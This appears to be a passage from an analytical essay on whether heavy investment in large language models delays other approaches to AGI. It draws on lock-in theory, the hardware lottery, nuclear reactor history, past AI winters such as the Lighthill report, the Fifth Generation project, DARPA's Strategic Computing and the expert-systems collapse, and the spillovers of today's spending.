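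The study leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their results. It also leaves out publicly traded companies such as Google and Meta, which have published far more. Even so, Chollet's complaint that the leading laboratories stopped publishing seems broadly right about OpenAI.

Companies have commercial reasons for this. In the same article, Nur Ahmed says that drug companies can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, while AI companies usually gain little from disclosure. The AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla cites Google's 2017 transformer paper as the classic warning. Google patented parts of the invention, but nobody paid for them, and competitors built their products on the idea.

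Trade secrets also affect what outside evaluators can report. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Safety concerns may also keep research inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff worry about releasing their strongest models at all. While the companies hold those models back, outside researchers can't study what the best LLMs can do or where they fail.

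Secrecy limits how much research on one approach helps another. If a company spends $50 million finding out that a method doesn't work and tells nobody, another group may spend as much to learn the same thing. Secrecy could also delay a change of direction. If scaling stopped producing improvements, the companies would know first, and those about to raise money would have good reason not to disclose it.

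But secrets in AI don't always last long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but didn't explain how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar results, along with its parameters and a paper describing its method. Outsiders could then build on DeepSeek's work, though they still couldn't tell which other methods OpenAI had tried and dropped.

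If researchers miss new ideas because there are too many papers, a company that publishes nothing avoids making that problem worse. A critic can consistently object to both secrecy and the volume of papers only by arguing that the field publishes too much minor work and too little of its most informative work.

### How an early lead grows

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the standard theory of lock-in. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), he asks what happens when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for example because users discover its faults and engineers correct them. Economists call this effect increasing returns. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is worth more to a railway when more connecting railways use it.

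Suppose a researcher's payoff from joining an approach is its merit plus 0.1 for every researcher who already uses it. Approach A has a merit of 5 and 50 users, so its payoff is 5 + 5 = 10. Approach B has a merit of 8 but only 5 users, so its payoff is 8 + 0.5 = 8.5. A newcomer therefore joins A. B would need 20 users to match A's current payoff, but it never gets them because newcomers keep joining A and increasing its lead.

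The payoff would be 13.5 if all 55 researchers used B, compared with 10.5 if they all used A. But anyone who leaves A alone gives up about 10 to get about 8.5. If eight left together, for example to form a new laboratory, A would have 42 users and B would have 13, and newcomers would start to choose B. Whether the field stays on A therefore depends partly on whether researchers can coordinate.

The longer a funder waits, the larger the grant needed to attract newcomers to B. A grant worth 2 points to anyone who joins B would work today, because B would then offer 10.5. After ten more people have joined A, A will offer 11 and the same grant will no longer be enough. Arthur concludes that small subsidies can't revive a technology once its rival is far enough ahead, while a large one may drive the rival out.

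In Arthur's model, people differ in which technology they prefer, and they arrive in random order. Suppose half of all researchers think A is better by 1 point, the other half think B is better by 3 points, and each user again adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they choose. Both start with no users. The field as a whole would do better with B, since B's supporters have more to gain. But if A happens to get 31 users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and if B gets 11 ahead, everyone chooses B. Until then, A's lead follows a random walk, and A takes the whole field about a quarter of the time.

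Arthur (1989) adds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that expectations can make lock-in more likely. In AI, for example, doctoral students might choose to work on LLMs because they expect employers to want that experience.

A funding boom could therefore hurt B even if nobody leaves it. In the first example, B would need a merit above 9.5 to attract the next newcomer. If a boom brought 100 more researchers into the field and all of them joined A, B would need a merit above 19.5. Its five researchers could work as fast as before, but they would have to produce a far more impressive result before anyone joined them. That could delay B considerably if it needs hundreds of people to reach AGI, but it hardly matters if five people can finish the job, as many of the respondents in 2009 might have thought.

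All this assumes that every new user makes an approach more attractive, but Arthur recognises that popularity can also make it less attractive. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because the best sites for dams run out. LLM research likewise becomes less attractive when chips are scarce or many teams chase the same result. Benefits can also level off. In the first example, if only the first 20 users of each approach had added anything, A would offer 7 and B would still offer 8.5, so newcomers would choose B. An LLM researcher gains from shared code and experienced colleagues, but probably gains much less from the hundred-thousandth colleague than from the hundredth.

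A funder can't see an approach's merit separately from its popularity. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), a fashionable class of models attracts more follow-up work and tuning, which improves its results, and people then mistake its popularity for superiority. In the example, the funder sees 10 and 8.5 rather than 5 and 8, and may well conclude that A is the better approach.

Ordinary procedures can also make a large field harder to redirect. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026), an essay that offers arguments and historical cases rather than new data, gives the example of grant agencies asking for preliminary results. Researchers can produce those much more easily with an established method than with one that still needs its basic tools.

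### The hardware lottery

A research idea can also win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker (2020) calls this "the hardware lottery".

Her main example is the long delay before most researchers accepted neural networks. Training one is mostly a matter of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a computer can do many of these multiplications at the same time. Ordinary processors were good at following complicated instructions one after another, but wasted time moving data to and from memory. Graphics chips could do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

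Software favoured symbolic AI over neural networks. Until the mid-1990s, many AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logic but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Several of the specialised AI computers built in the 1980s, including those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, also suited logic better. Public money had paid for much of this equipment, so funding one approach did leave behind tools that were poorly suited to another.

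Hooker worries that specialised AI chips now do the same for standard neural networks. She cites capsule networks, an unusual image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. Developing a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, so few researchers could have built one for capsule networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about text diffusion, in which a model drafts many words at once and then refines them. It also accepts that chips speed up research on the ideas that suit them.

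Neither example proves that chips have held back a better idea. Hooker herself says it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks might have failed on any chip. Text diffusion models often use transformers internally, and Google demonstrated one in May 2025, so today's chips can't be a very serious obstacle to them.

Researchers also influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language research, recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build it. At the prices Hooker quotes, a company that has raised $1 billion could develop a chip for less than a tenth of that sum, though an advanced chip now costs more. Since most of the well-funded rivals to LLMs need the same chips, current hardware gives LLMs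 an advantage over only some of their competitors.

### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to the argument about AGI, because a large sponsor put its money behind one design early. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, known as light water, to cool the core and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Engineers also developed reactors that used gas and graphite, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

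*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 2009, first published in 1990) attributes the dominance of light water reactors largely to early adoption and heavy development, although people considered them inferior to other technologies. The US Navy had chosen them for submarines, where compactness matters far more than on land. Klinger and colleagues cite this case as a warning for AI.

Power reactors received a large share of U.S. federal research money. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after the Second World War and about 10% by the early 1960s. On average, the commission spent around 40% of its research money on power reactors. That is roughly 4% to 8% of all federal research spending, although some of it paid for other designs.

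It is less certain that the world would have had better reactors without this money. Britain chose gas-cooled reactors instead, and one of them, Dungeness B, took nearly two decades to produce its first electricity. Britain's next new design used light water. Canada did better with heavy-water reactors, which it has run for decades. Cowan could reply that the other designs would have improved more if they had received as much development as light water. Arthur's theory predicts this, but it makes the claim that light water is inferior hard to test.

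Even if light water was the wrong choice, the spending on it quickly produced working power stations, so the case doesn't show that money delayed nuclear power. The complaint is that different spending might have produced better stations. Being stuck with an approach that can't reach AGI would be worse, because no amount of refinement would make it work. But people would also have a much stronger reason to switch, since an electricity company could still use a second-best reactor, while an investor who wanted AGI would still be looking for a way to get it.

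### Google DeepMind's argument

The clearest recent statement that newcomers will struggle comes from people who work on the dominant approach. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect the current paradigm to continue for the foreseeable future. They need a view on this because their safety methods might not work on a very different kind of AI.

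One argument is that the current paradigm has a first-mover advantage. Companies have already invested in equipment designed for it, and universities and employers have trained people to work on it. The cost of training the leading systems grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. In 2023, people enrolled 6.8 million times in AI courses on Coursera, an online education company. A new paradigm could not use all this equipment and expertise as efficiently.

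Shah and colleagues also argue that the current paradigm's success reduces the incentive to fund anything else. An unproven alternative is riskier, takes longer to pay off, and might make existing investments worthless if it succeeded. They acknowledge that if the leading systems keep needing more computing, their rising cost would make a cheaper alternative more attractive. On balance, they expect the current paradigm to keep attracting the vast majority of research investment.

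But Shah and colleagues define that paradigm broadly, as any approach that combines large amounts of computing and data with learning and search, so reinforcement learning counts as well as LLMs. That definition covers Silver's company and probably LeCun's. Their two examples of rival approaches are copying human minds into computers and building systems that do very little learning. They think no rival is nearly as promising as the current paradigm. The paper therefore doesn't show whether LLMs are crowding out LeCun's world models.

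The argument about incentives also depends on LLMs continuing to improve. While they do, it makes sense for most money to stay with them, and a critic has to show that they are heading for a limit that investors can't see. If progress stalls, the reasons Shah and colleagues give become much weaker, because alternatives look less risky and companies have less to lose by switching. Companies might still take years to change course, since Anthropic and others have signed long-term contracts for computing.

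### How AI has changed direction before

Symbolic AI lost its dominance of the field even though it had most of the advantages Arthur describes. In the 1980s it had the money, the programming languages, the special computers and most of the teachers.

The case can also support the theory of lock-in, because the change took so long. Hooker notes that many of the necessary algorithms existed about three decades before researchers widely accepted neural networks. But for much of that time computers were too slow, so researchers had good reason to use something else. Suppose better funding could have produced special chips ten times as fast as ordinary ones. If ordinary chips double in speed every two years, they would catch up in about seven years, or about 13 if the special chips were a hundred times as fast. So, roughly, the field's choice of hardware could have delayed neural networks by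 a decade, but probably not by three. A shortage of training data would have slowed them whatever the hardware.

Training the network that won the 2012 photograph contest was also quick and cheap. Krizhevsky needed only about a week and two graphics chips made for playing games. A small university team could therefore publicly beat the established methods, which had more researchers behind them, on a test that everyone in computer vision already accepted.

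The transformer spread even faster. Google researchers described it in June 2017. By the end of 2018 both OpenAI and Google had built influential language models on it, and by 2020 it was beginning to take over image recognition as well. But it was less of an outsider than neural networks had been, because it replaced one kind of neural network with another and people could train it with the same chips, software and data. It also suited the chips better than its predecessors, which had to process a sentence one word after another. Its rapid spread shows that a large field can change its methods quickly when switching is easy, but it is little evidence of how a field would respond to an approach that would make most of the equipment useless.

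Both changes also depended on open publication. Krizhevsky and his colleagues published their methods, and so did Google. A company that invented something as useful as the transformer today might keep it secret for as long as it could. The company might switch quickly, but everyone else would have to rediscover the idea or hire somebody who knew it.

Another obstacle is that a promising approach may look worse than established ones until it is tested at a large scale. Shah and colleagues note that in image recognition, transformers did better than the established networks only after training on far more than the million or so pictures in the standard collection. A funder who had tested them on that collection alone would have rejected them. Google could afford the larger test, and transformers' success with language gave it a reason to try. An approach without an earlier success could need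 a similarly large test and never get it. The risk is greatest for an approach that also runs badly on existing chips, as capsule networks did, because the same test would cost far more.

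## What happens to funding when the promises fail

Expensive tests of new approaches become even harder to fund if a boom ends badly. Researchers or companies attract money by promising more than they can deliver, and the results disappoint. Funders may then cut the whole field, including work that was going well, because they can't easily tell which work deserved the money. The experts who could advise them are often the people who made the promises. Researchers call such a period of deep cuts an AI winter.

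A flawed approach could harm a sound one by bringing on a funding winter, even if the two never competed for people or computers. In the earlier boom-and-collapse example, AGI arrived ten years late because effort on the right approach fell to a quarter of what it had been before the boom. A smaller fall might have done no harm, since a field whose funding doubles and then drops by a third still has more money than it started with.

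In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh explains that early AI depended heavily on promises because its laboratories had to persuade a small number of rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. A few laboratories did most of the work, and they needed large, expensive computers and had almost nothing to sell. Sponsors could also leave quickly. American funding for machine translation dried up after a panel that reported to the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA gave a damning account of the field's progress in 1966.

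### The Lighthill report

In 1971 Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of science at British universities, approached the mathematician James Lighthill about reviewing AI research. Lighthill was an authority on fluid flow and had never worked on AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1972) presents the survey as the view of a lay person who had spent two months with the literature. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), which draws on Lighthill's papers, puts the work at 39 days, for which he claimed £491.40.

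Lighthill approved of research on industrial automation, and of using computers to study the brain. He thought little of the work, much of it on building robots, that was supposed to join the two into a general science of machine intelligence. One reason was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten choices at each step, there are ten billion ways to take ten steps, and an eleventh step multiplies that by ten. A computer ten times as fast can therefore look only one step further ahead in the same time. Lighthill was right that this defeated many programs of the time, and faster computers alone would not have solved the problem.

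Disappointment with AI was only part of the reason for Lighthill's report, which is famous for bringing on an AI winter. According to Haigh, the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important centre of AI research in Britain. Agar found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) connects this with the council's worries about cost. So the council was already looking for a way to save money, and AI's unkept promises made that easier.

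British AI took about ten years to recover. In 1982 Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed the field for the research council and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham's opinion carries some weight because he had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973. Lighthill replied that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, since the university had reorganised AI research there and sidelined Michie. Large-scale funding returned soon afterwards with the Alvey programme, Britain's response to a Japanese computing project.

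There is much less evidence of a winter outside Britain. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers at the time, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, nearly tripled from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Some American laboratories did lose money or freedom, but Haigh attributes this to Congress, which was worried about military influence over universities and in 1973 barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military use. Membership figures measure interest rather than grants, and Haigh accepts that the best-funded laboratories may have suffered, but growth on this scale shows that the field as a whole didn't collapse.

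Neural network research had little funding to lose in the cuts, because most of the money had already gone to symbolic AI after *Perceptrons*. Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student at Edinburgh when the Lighthill report came out, working on neural networks when they were out of fashion. He later had trouble finding money in Britain and moved to the United States, where he contributed to the revival of 1986. Blaming Lighthill for this would be unfair, since neural networks were unpopular almost everywhere and he had spoken up for research on the brain.

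### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 and set up a research institute, ICOT, to run it. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the project's cost as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

The project made two technical bets. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* states that logical inference from stored knowledge would be the central function of future computers, so ICOT chose logic programming as its basic method. In logic programming, a person writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. For example, given a rule defining a grandmother and the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, it can deduce that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. The other bet was that computers would have to make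 many such deductions at once, on parallel machines with hundreds of processors.

Much of this worked technically. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994), ICOT's own account, describes machines with about 1,000 processors. A theorem-proving program ran on one of them, and its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. A later version settled some open problems in algebra. Bibel, an outside reviewer, praised the "enormous gains" from parallelism and the use of logic as a single framework for designing both machines and software in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992).

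But hardly anyone could use the results. A committee that MITI appointed found that they had academic value but were too far from the market's needs for computer companies to sell within a few years. All the major software ran only on the project's own machines, and by 1992 manufacturers were beginning to sell general-purpose parallel computers that ran the common operating system Unix. ICOT spent its last two years rewriting its programs for them. Uchida gives the figures for the end of the project:

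| Financial year | Budget (billion yen) | ICOT staff | Staff at contracted companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.2 | 90 | 500 |
| 1992 | 3.6 | 60 | 200 |
| 1993 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |
| 1994 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |

The budget fell by 82% in two years. MITI had planned a project of about ten years, so this was more or less the scheduled end of the money rather than an AI winter. Most of the researchers were on loan from companies and went back to them. About 30 people from the project moved to major universities, and many of them earned doctorates for their work on it. ICOT gave its software away, and by late 1994 more than 2,100 people had copied some of it. That is a small return on ¥54 billion. However, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, object to judging the project commercially, because its main purpose was basic research to benefit the international community.

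Few people outside Japan saw the Fifth Generation project that way in the early 1980s. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American expert-systems researcher, presented it as a threat to American industry and called for a national programme in response. The United States, Britain and the European Community all started large computing programmes. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thinks the project's main effect outside Japan was on how governments organised research, because European companies and universities had previously had very little contact.

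The Fifth Generation's promises increased AI funding in several countries for most of a decade rather than crowding it out, although much of the money went to the same symbolic methods. The project's disappointing end doesn't seem to have reduced funding for neural networks in Japan. MITI's next big computing programme, Real World Computing, began in 1992 and included them.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

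The American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent just over $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. The standard history is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the study but withdrew its support before it was finished, and never gave the historians full access to its files. That makes the book less complete than it might have been, but probably more independent.

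DARPA promised Congress three military applications: a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage a battle. These would depend on advances in expert systems, computer vision, speech recognition and language understanding, running on new parallel computers. DARPA was betting that these technologies were ready to advance quickly and that somebody could then connect them into a general machine intelligence.

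The budget for DARPA's programme started to fall short before anyone could know whether the programme would succeed. The plan was to spend $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in each following year. DARPA had $68.2 million in 1985, about $104 million in 1986, $102.3 million in 1987 and $132 million in 1988, roughly a quarter less than planned over the four years. Some of the shortfall arose because DARPA handed several projects to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. A new law to reduce the federal deficit forced further cuts in 1986, and these fell more heavily on the rest of the Pentagon because Reagan exempted missile defence. Some of DARPA's leaders were also sceptical about AI or preferred to fund weapons and aircraft.

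The funding cut that best fits the story of an AI winter came in late 1987, when Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. Schwartz thought AI was possible in principle but lacked basic ideas. He compared the programme to trying to row to the Moon, which is impossible however many people row and however hard they try. Funding for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, and he ended the self-driving vehicle project.

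Schwartz didn't cut everything equally, though. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990, less than they had received in 1986. He gave more to speech recognition, which was making measurable progress, and to NavLab, Carnegie Mellon University's experimental vehicle. He also began to fund neural networks, and a Carnegie Mellon student, Dean Pomerleau, soon trained a small one to steer NavLab along a road. Schwartz's successor, Barry Boehm, restored the money for AI after he arrived in November 1989, so DARPA's own AI winter lasted only two or three years.

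Schwartz's cuts are a poor example of funders cutting sound and unsound work alike. His judgement looks fairly good in hindsight, since he took money from expert systems and gave some to neural networks. But he could judge the work for himself, as a mathematician with his own research in computing. The researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed him three years of measured progress, heard that he saw no new ideas, and thought he had made up his mind in advance.

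The 1986 budget cuts did more damage to work that was going well. Stephen Squires, who ran the parallel computing programme, protected the construction of new machines, cutting it by less than 4%, but took 86% from the rest, including general software and programming tools. Years later, government auditors complained that DARPA had overemphasised hardware and that the software was still too primitive.

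The programme never produced the machine intelligence it had promised. Roland and Shiman conclude that it failed "for want of connection", because nobody could plan how to join components that researchers had yet to invent. Expert systems and vision disappointed most. But by the autumn of 1988, DARPA estimated that the programme had helped 100 people earn doctorates and 120 earn master's degrees. By late 1989, a speech system could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy. A planning program called DART helped the army move troops to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Mach, an operating system that the programme supported, later became part of the software in Apple's computers and phones.

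Thinking Machines, which built the programme's best-known parallel computer, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Its investors lost money, but researchers elsewhere went on using parallel computing, and training large neural networks now depends on it.

### The collapse of expert systems

An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist by following rules of the form "if this is true, do that". People called knowledge engineers interviewed the specialist, wrote down the rules and corrected them when the program made mistakes. The most famous expert system, XCON, worked out which parts a customer's computer needed. Its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), claimed that XCON and a related system saved the company more than $40 million a year.

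Companies and investors rushed in, and *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Some start-ups sold "shells", expert systems without the rules, which customers added themselves. Others sold expensive computers designed for Lisp, the language most AI researchers programmed in.

In 1984, while the AI boom was still growing, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case to a meeting of AI researchers. The Strategic Computing Initiative and the Fifth Generation would fail, every start-up would collapse, and funders would turn against the whole field. Researchers would then rush to rename their projects. In another column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh judges that by the end of the decade events were unfolding as McDermott had described.

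Accounts differ on why the market collapsed. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* blames the special hardware, which couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers. That explains why the makers of Lisp machines failed, but not why companies selling shells didn't prosper even after shells became available for ordinary computers. Haigh explains the shells better, saying that customers had to hire new experts to maintain a system meant to replace experts. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. A company that saved $40 million a year could afford them, but few others could. Expert systems were also unreliable outside the narrow subject their rules covered, and they couldn't learn.

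This was the longest winter. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s, according to another column in Communications of the ACM. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer places for doctoral students and young researchers. But universities don't seem to have dropped their AI courses, and most established professors stayed. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

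These measures probably exaggerate the loss because they track only work labelled "AI". As McDermott had predicted, researchers renamed their projects. Haigh notes that work on neural networks continued as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". A researcher who adopted one of those labels would drop out of the AI statistics while doing the same job. Some of the technology dropped out too. According to Senator, rule-based processing became a feature of ordinary database software, where it was far more useful than in a separate product.

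The failure of expert systems both helped and hurt neural networks. The boom had been bad for them because the people who wrote the textbooks and ran the big laboratories worked on symbolic AI. Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences of her widely used 1983 textbook. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, the loss of faith in the old methods created space for new ideas. A crash can therefore end lock-in, but this one also left less money for pursuing those ideas. By the 1990s, according to IEEE Spectrum, neural networks were as unfashionable as symbolic AI.

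It is hard to say which effect was larger. Neural networks did not advance quickly even where they were still funded, which suggests that the winter was not the main obstacle. They mostly had to wait for faster computers and more data, which AI funding could do little to provide. The winter probably delayed them by some years, particularly by reducing the number of students, but few of the 25 years between the crash and 2012 can be confidently attributed to it.

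### Could it happen again?

Marcus thinks the present boom is already a mistake. In a 2026 post on X, he called the spending "sheer insanity" and the "greatest capital misallocation in history", according to Moneywise's *NYU professor Gary Marcus says Silicon Valley's AI spending is the greatest* (2026). He is claiming that the money could do more good elsewhere. To show that the spending slows research, he would need evidence of a collapse in funding, or of the kind of funding starvation he described to AFP.

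Funding could collapse if progress stopped. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off by 2030, for example because developers run short of data or energy, but equally plausible that it will continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. Companies are building data centres for the demand they expect several years from now. If models stopped improving, customers might still pay for them, but investors who had expected much better ones would have good reason to stop investing.

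Debt could make such a disappointment worse. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on course to sell more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Circular financing is a particular problem because it makes companies depend on each other. If a chip maker invests in an AI developer that uses the money to buy its chips, and the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. A company in debt also has to keep paying interest when its revenue falls, so it has less time to wait for better results.

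However, LLMs have far more customers than any earlier kind of AI. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by early 2026. Rijo reported that Anthropic alone had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of the year. Companies and investors put $1 billion into expert systems in 1985, which would be about $3 billion today. Anthropic now takes in that much from customers about every 16 days. The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing had almost no customers apart from the governments that paid for them, so one official's loss of faith could do a lot of harm.

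Revenue doesn't rule out a crash. XCON saved DEC money, but the market for expert systems collapsed because most buyers couldn't repeat DEC's success. Senator cites a finding that 95% of companies' trial projects with generative AI were failing, though that figure is from 2025 and sales have grown enormously since. Some of today's revenue also comes from start-ups that pay for AI with investors' money, and they would stop buying if the investors left. Even healthy sales can disappoint people who expected more. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter despite its sales.

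Senator describes three ways for a boom to end. The first is disillusionment, which happened to expert systems. The second is realism, in which expectations fall gradually until they match what the technology can do. The third is an "explosion", in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. For LLMs, a financial crash followed by continued use seems more likely than a repeat of the 1980s. People stopped buying expert systems because the systems weren't worth the trouble, but hundreds of millions of people already find LLMs useful and would still find them useful if share prices fell.

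### Investors' losses and research losses

Investors can lose a great deal of money without setting research back. Suppose a fund puts $1 billion into an AI company, which spends it on computers and salaries and then fails. The fund loses its money, but the researchers keep what they learned, and another company can buy the computers. Research suffers only if people who would have funded the next year's work now refuse to. Even then, if the company was pursuing a dead end, the lost funding may not hurt the approach that will eventually succeed.

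The harm a crash would do to research also depends on how far budgets have already risen. OpenAI's research and development spending more than doubled in 2025, to about $19 billion. A cut of a third, about the size of DARPA's between 1987 and 1989, would leave OpenAI with nearly $13 billion, well above its 2024 level. A cut of 82%, like the Fifth Generation project's, would leave about $3.5 billion.

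Those sums are a poor guide to what a company would cut. Anthropic, for example, has already committed to much of its future spending on computing. Such a developer can save money quickly only on things it hasn't yet committed to, such as new staff and speculative experiments. Squires faced a similar choice in 1986 when he kept the machines and cut the software. A company under pressure from its lenders would probably keep improving the product customers pay for and drop the small team looking for a replacement for it.

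The companies working on rival approaches are even more exposed. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for research out of profits, and the LLM developers have customers. Most of the newer companies, such as LeCun's AMI Labs, depend largely on money they have already raised. If AMI Labs spends its $1 billion at $250 million a year, it can survive a crash that lasts three or four years, but attendance at AI conferences fell for about 13 years after 1986.

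## What money spent on the wrong approach still buys

A small company like AMI Labs could survive a crash more easily if the boom left behind cheap computers, good software and research it could use. Spending is now so large that these spillovers could matter even if each dollar contributed very little. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend at least $720 billion on long-lived assets in 2026. If one dollar in 7,000 of that helped an approach that receives $100 million of effort a year, the approach would gain about $100 million, which is roughly the most that displacement could take from it in a year.

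Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats spillovers as a reason to expect too little investment. A company that pays for research ignores the benefit to everyone else, so it spends less than would be best for society. But the model measures all progress in methods by the amount of computing saved, so it can't represent a dead end. How much a rival approach gains from the research depends on what the money bought.

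### Chips, data centres and people

The best-known spillover in AI came from video games. A game has to calculate the colour of a million or more pixels dozens of times a second, and it can calculate each one separately, so graphics chips are designed to do many simple calculations at once. Players bought tens of millions of these chips, and those sales paid for the chips' development and kept prices low.

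At first, anyone who wanted to use a graphics chip for science had to write the calculation as instructions for drawing an image. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, software that let people program its chips more or less directly. Two years later Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford University reported that a graphics chip trained some neural networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor. In 2012 Krizhevsky won the photograph contest using two graphics chips.

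This shows how large an unplanned benefit can be, but the example favors the optimists. Players were paying for games, so their money drew hardly anybody away from neural networks, whereas money for LLMs does draw people away from other approaches. The Lisp machines of the 1980s are a less encouraging comparison, because they were of little use outside symbolic AI.

Today's AI chips are closer to the game chips. Their main job is multiplying large tables of numbers, which is common in science and engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading developers at all, although some of the rest also runs LLMs. Other assets vary a good deal in how much a rival could reuse:

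| Asset | What a rival could use it for | What limits its use outside LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power connections | any large computing job | very little |
| AI chips | most neural networks, many scientific simulations | newer chips favour the rough, low-precision arithmetic that suits LLMs |
| General software, such as PyTorch | nearly any neural network | poor support for methods that don't use neural networks |
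| Software for serving LLMs to customers | very little | it assumes a model that writes one token at a time |
| Text collections | any system that learns from text | no help to one that learns from video or from its own actions |
| Engineers | running large experiments of many kinds | some of their skills apply only to LLMs |

A few chips are much more specialised. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced one that runs only transformers, and it would be useless to a rival that had stopped using transformers. But an engineer who has kept 10,000 chips working on one job for weeks has a skill that is needed for any large neural network.

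It is less clear whether training environments would be useful for a different approach. An environment is a task with an automatic check, such as a broken program and a test that passes once somebody fixes it. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves and reveals three very powerful internal models"). A company training a different kind of system by trial and error could use the same tasks if its system could read and write. But developers have little reason to give them away.

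Timing also limits the benefit. Servers last about six years, so a rival approach that needs another ten years of basic research won't use many of today's machines. It might use the buildings, the power lines and the chip factories. The boom also accounts for only part of the fall in the cost of computing. Genewein and colleagues note that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, most of which had nothing to do with LLMs. If the boom raised that to 1.6-fold for five years, a dollar would buy about 38% more computing at the end than it would have otherwise. That is a real gain, but rivals have to get through several years of high prices and shortages first.

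Cheap computing should help most where people already have an idea but can't afford to test it. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* points out that many of the founding ideas of AI date from the 1950s and 1960s, when nobody had the resources to carry them out. Some ideas that researchers now dismiss may be in the same position. More computing power helps much less when an approach still needs a theoretical breakthrough.

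### What an expensive failure teaches

Suppose exactly one of five approaches to AGI works, and each seems to have a 20% chance of being the right one. If one approach fails a test that the right one would certainly have passed, the chances of the other four rise to 25% each. If the right approach would have failed that test half the time, their chances rise only to about 22% each.

One argument for making at least one attempt at AGI very large is that people can always blame a small team's failure on its budget. If LLMs fall short of AGI after hundreds of billions of dollars, nobody will be able to say that they needed slightly more money. But developers keep changing what an LLM is, so each disappointment counts against only one version. LLMs might never fail clearly enough to persuade people to try other approaches.

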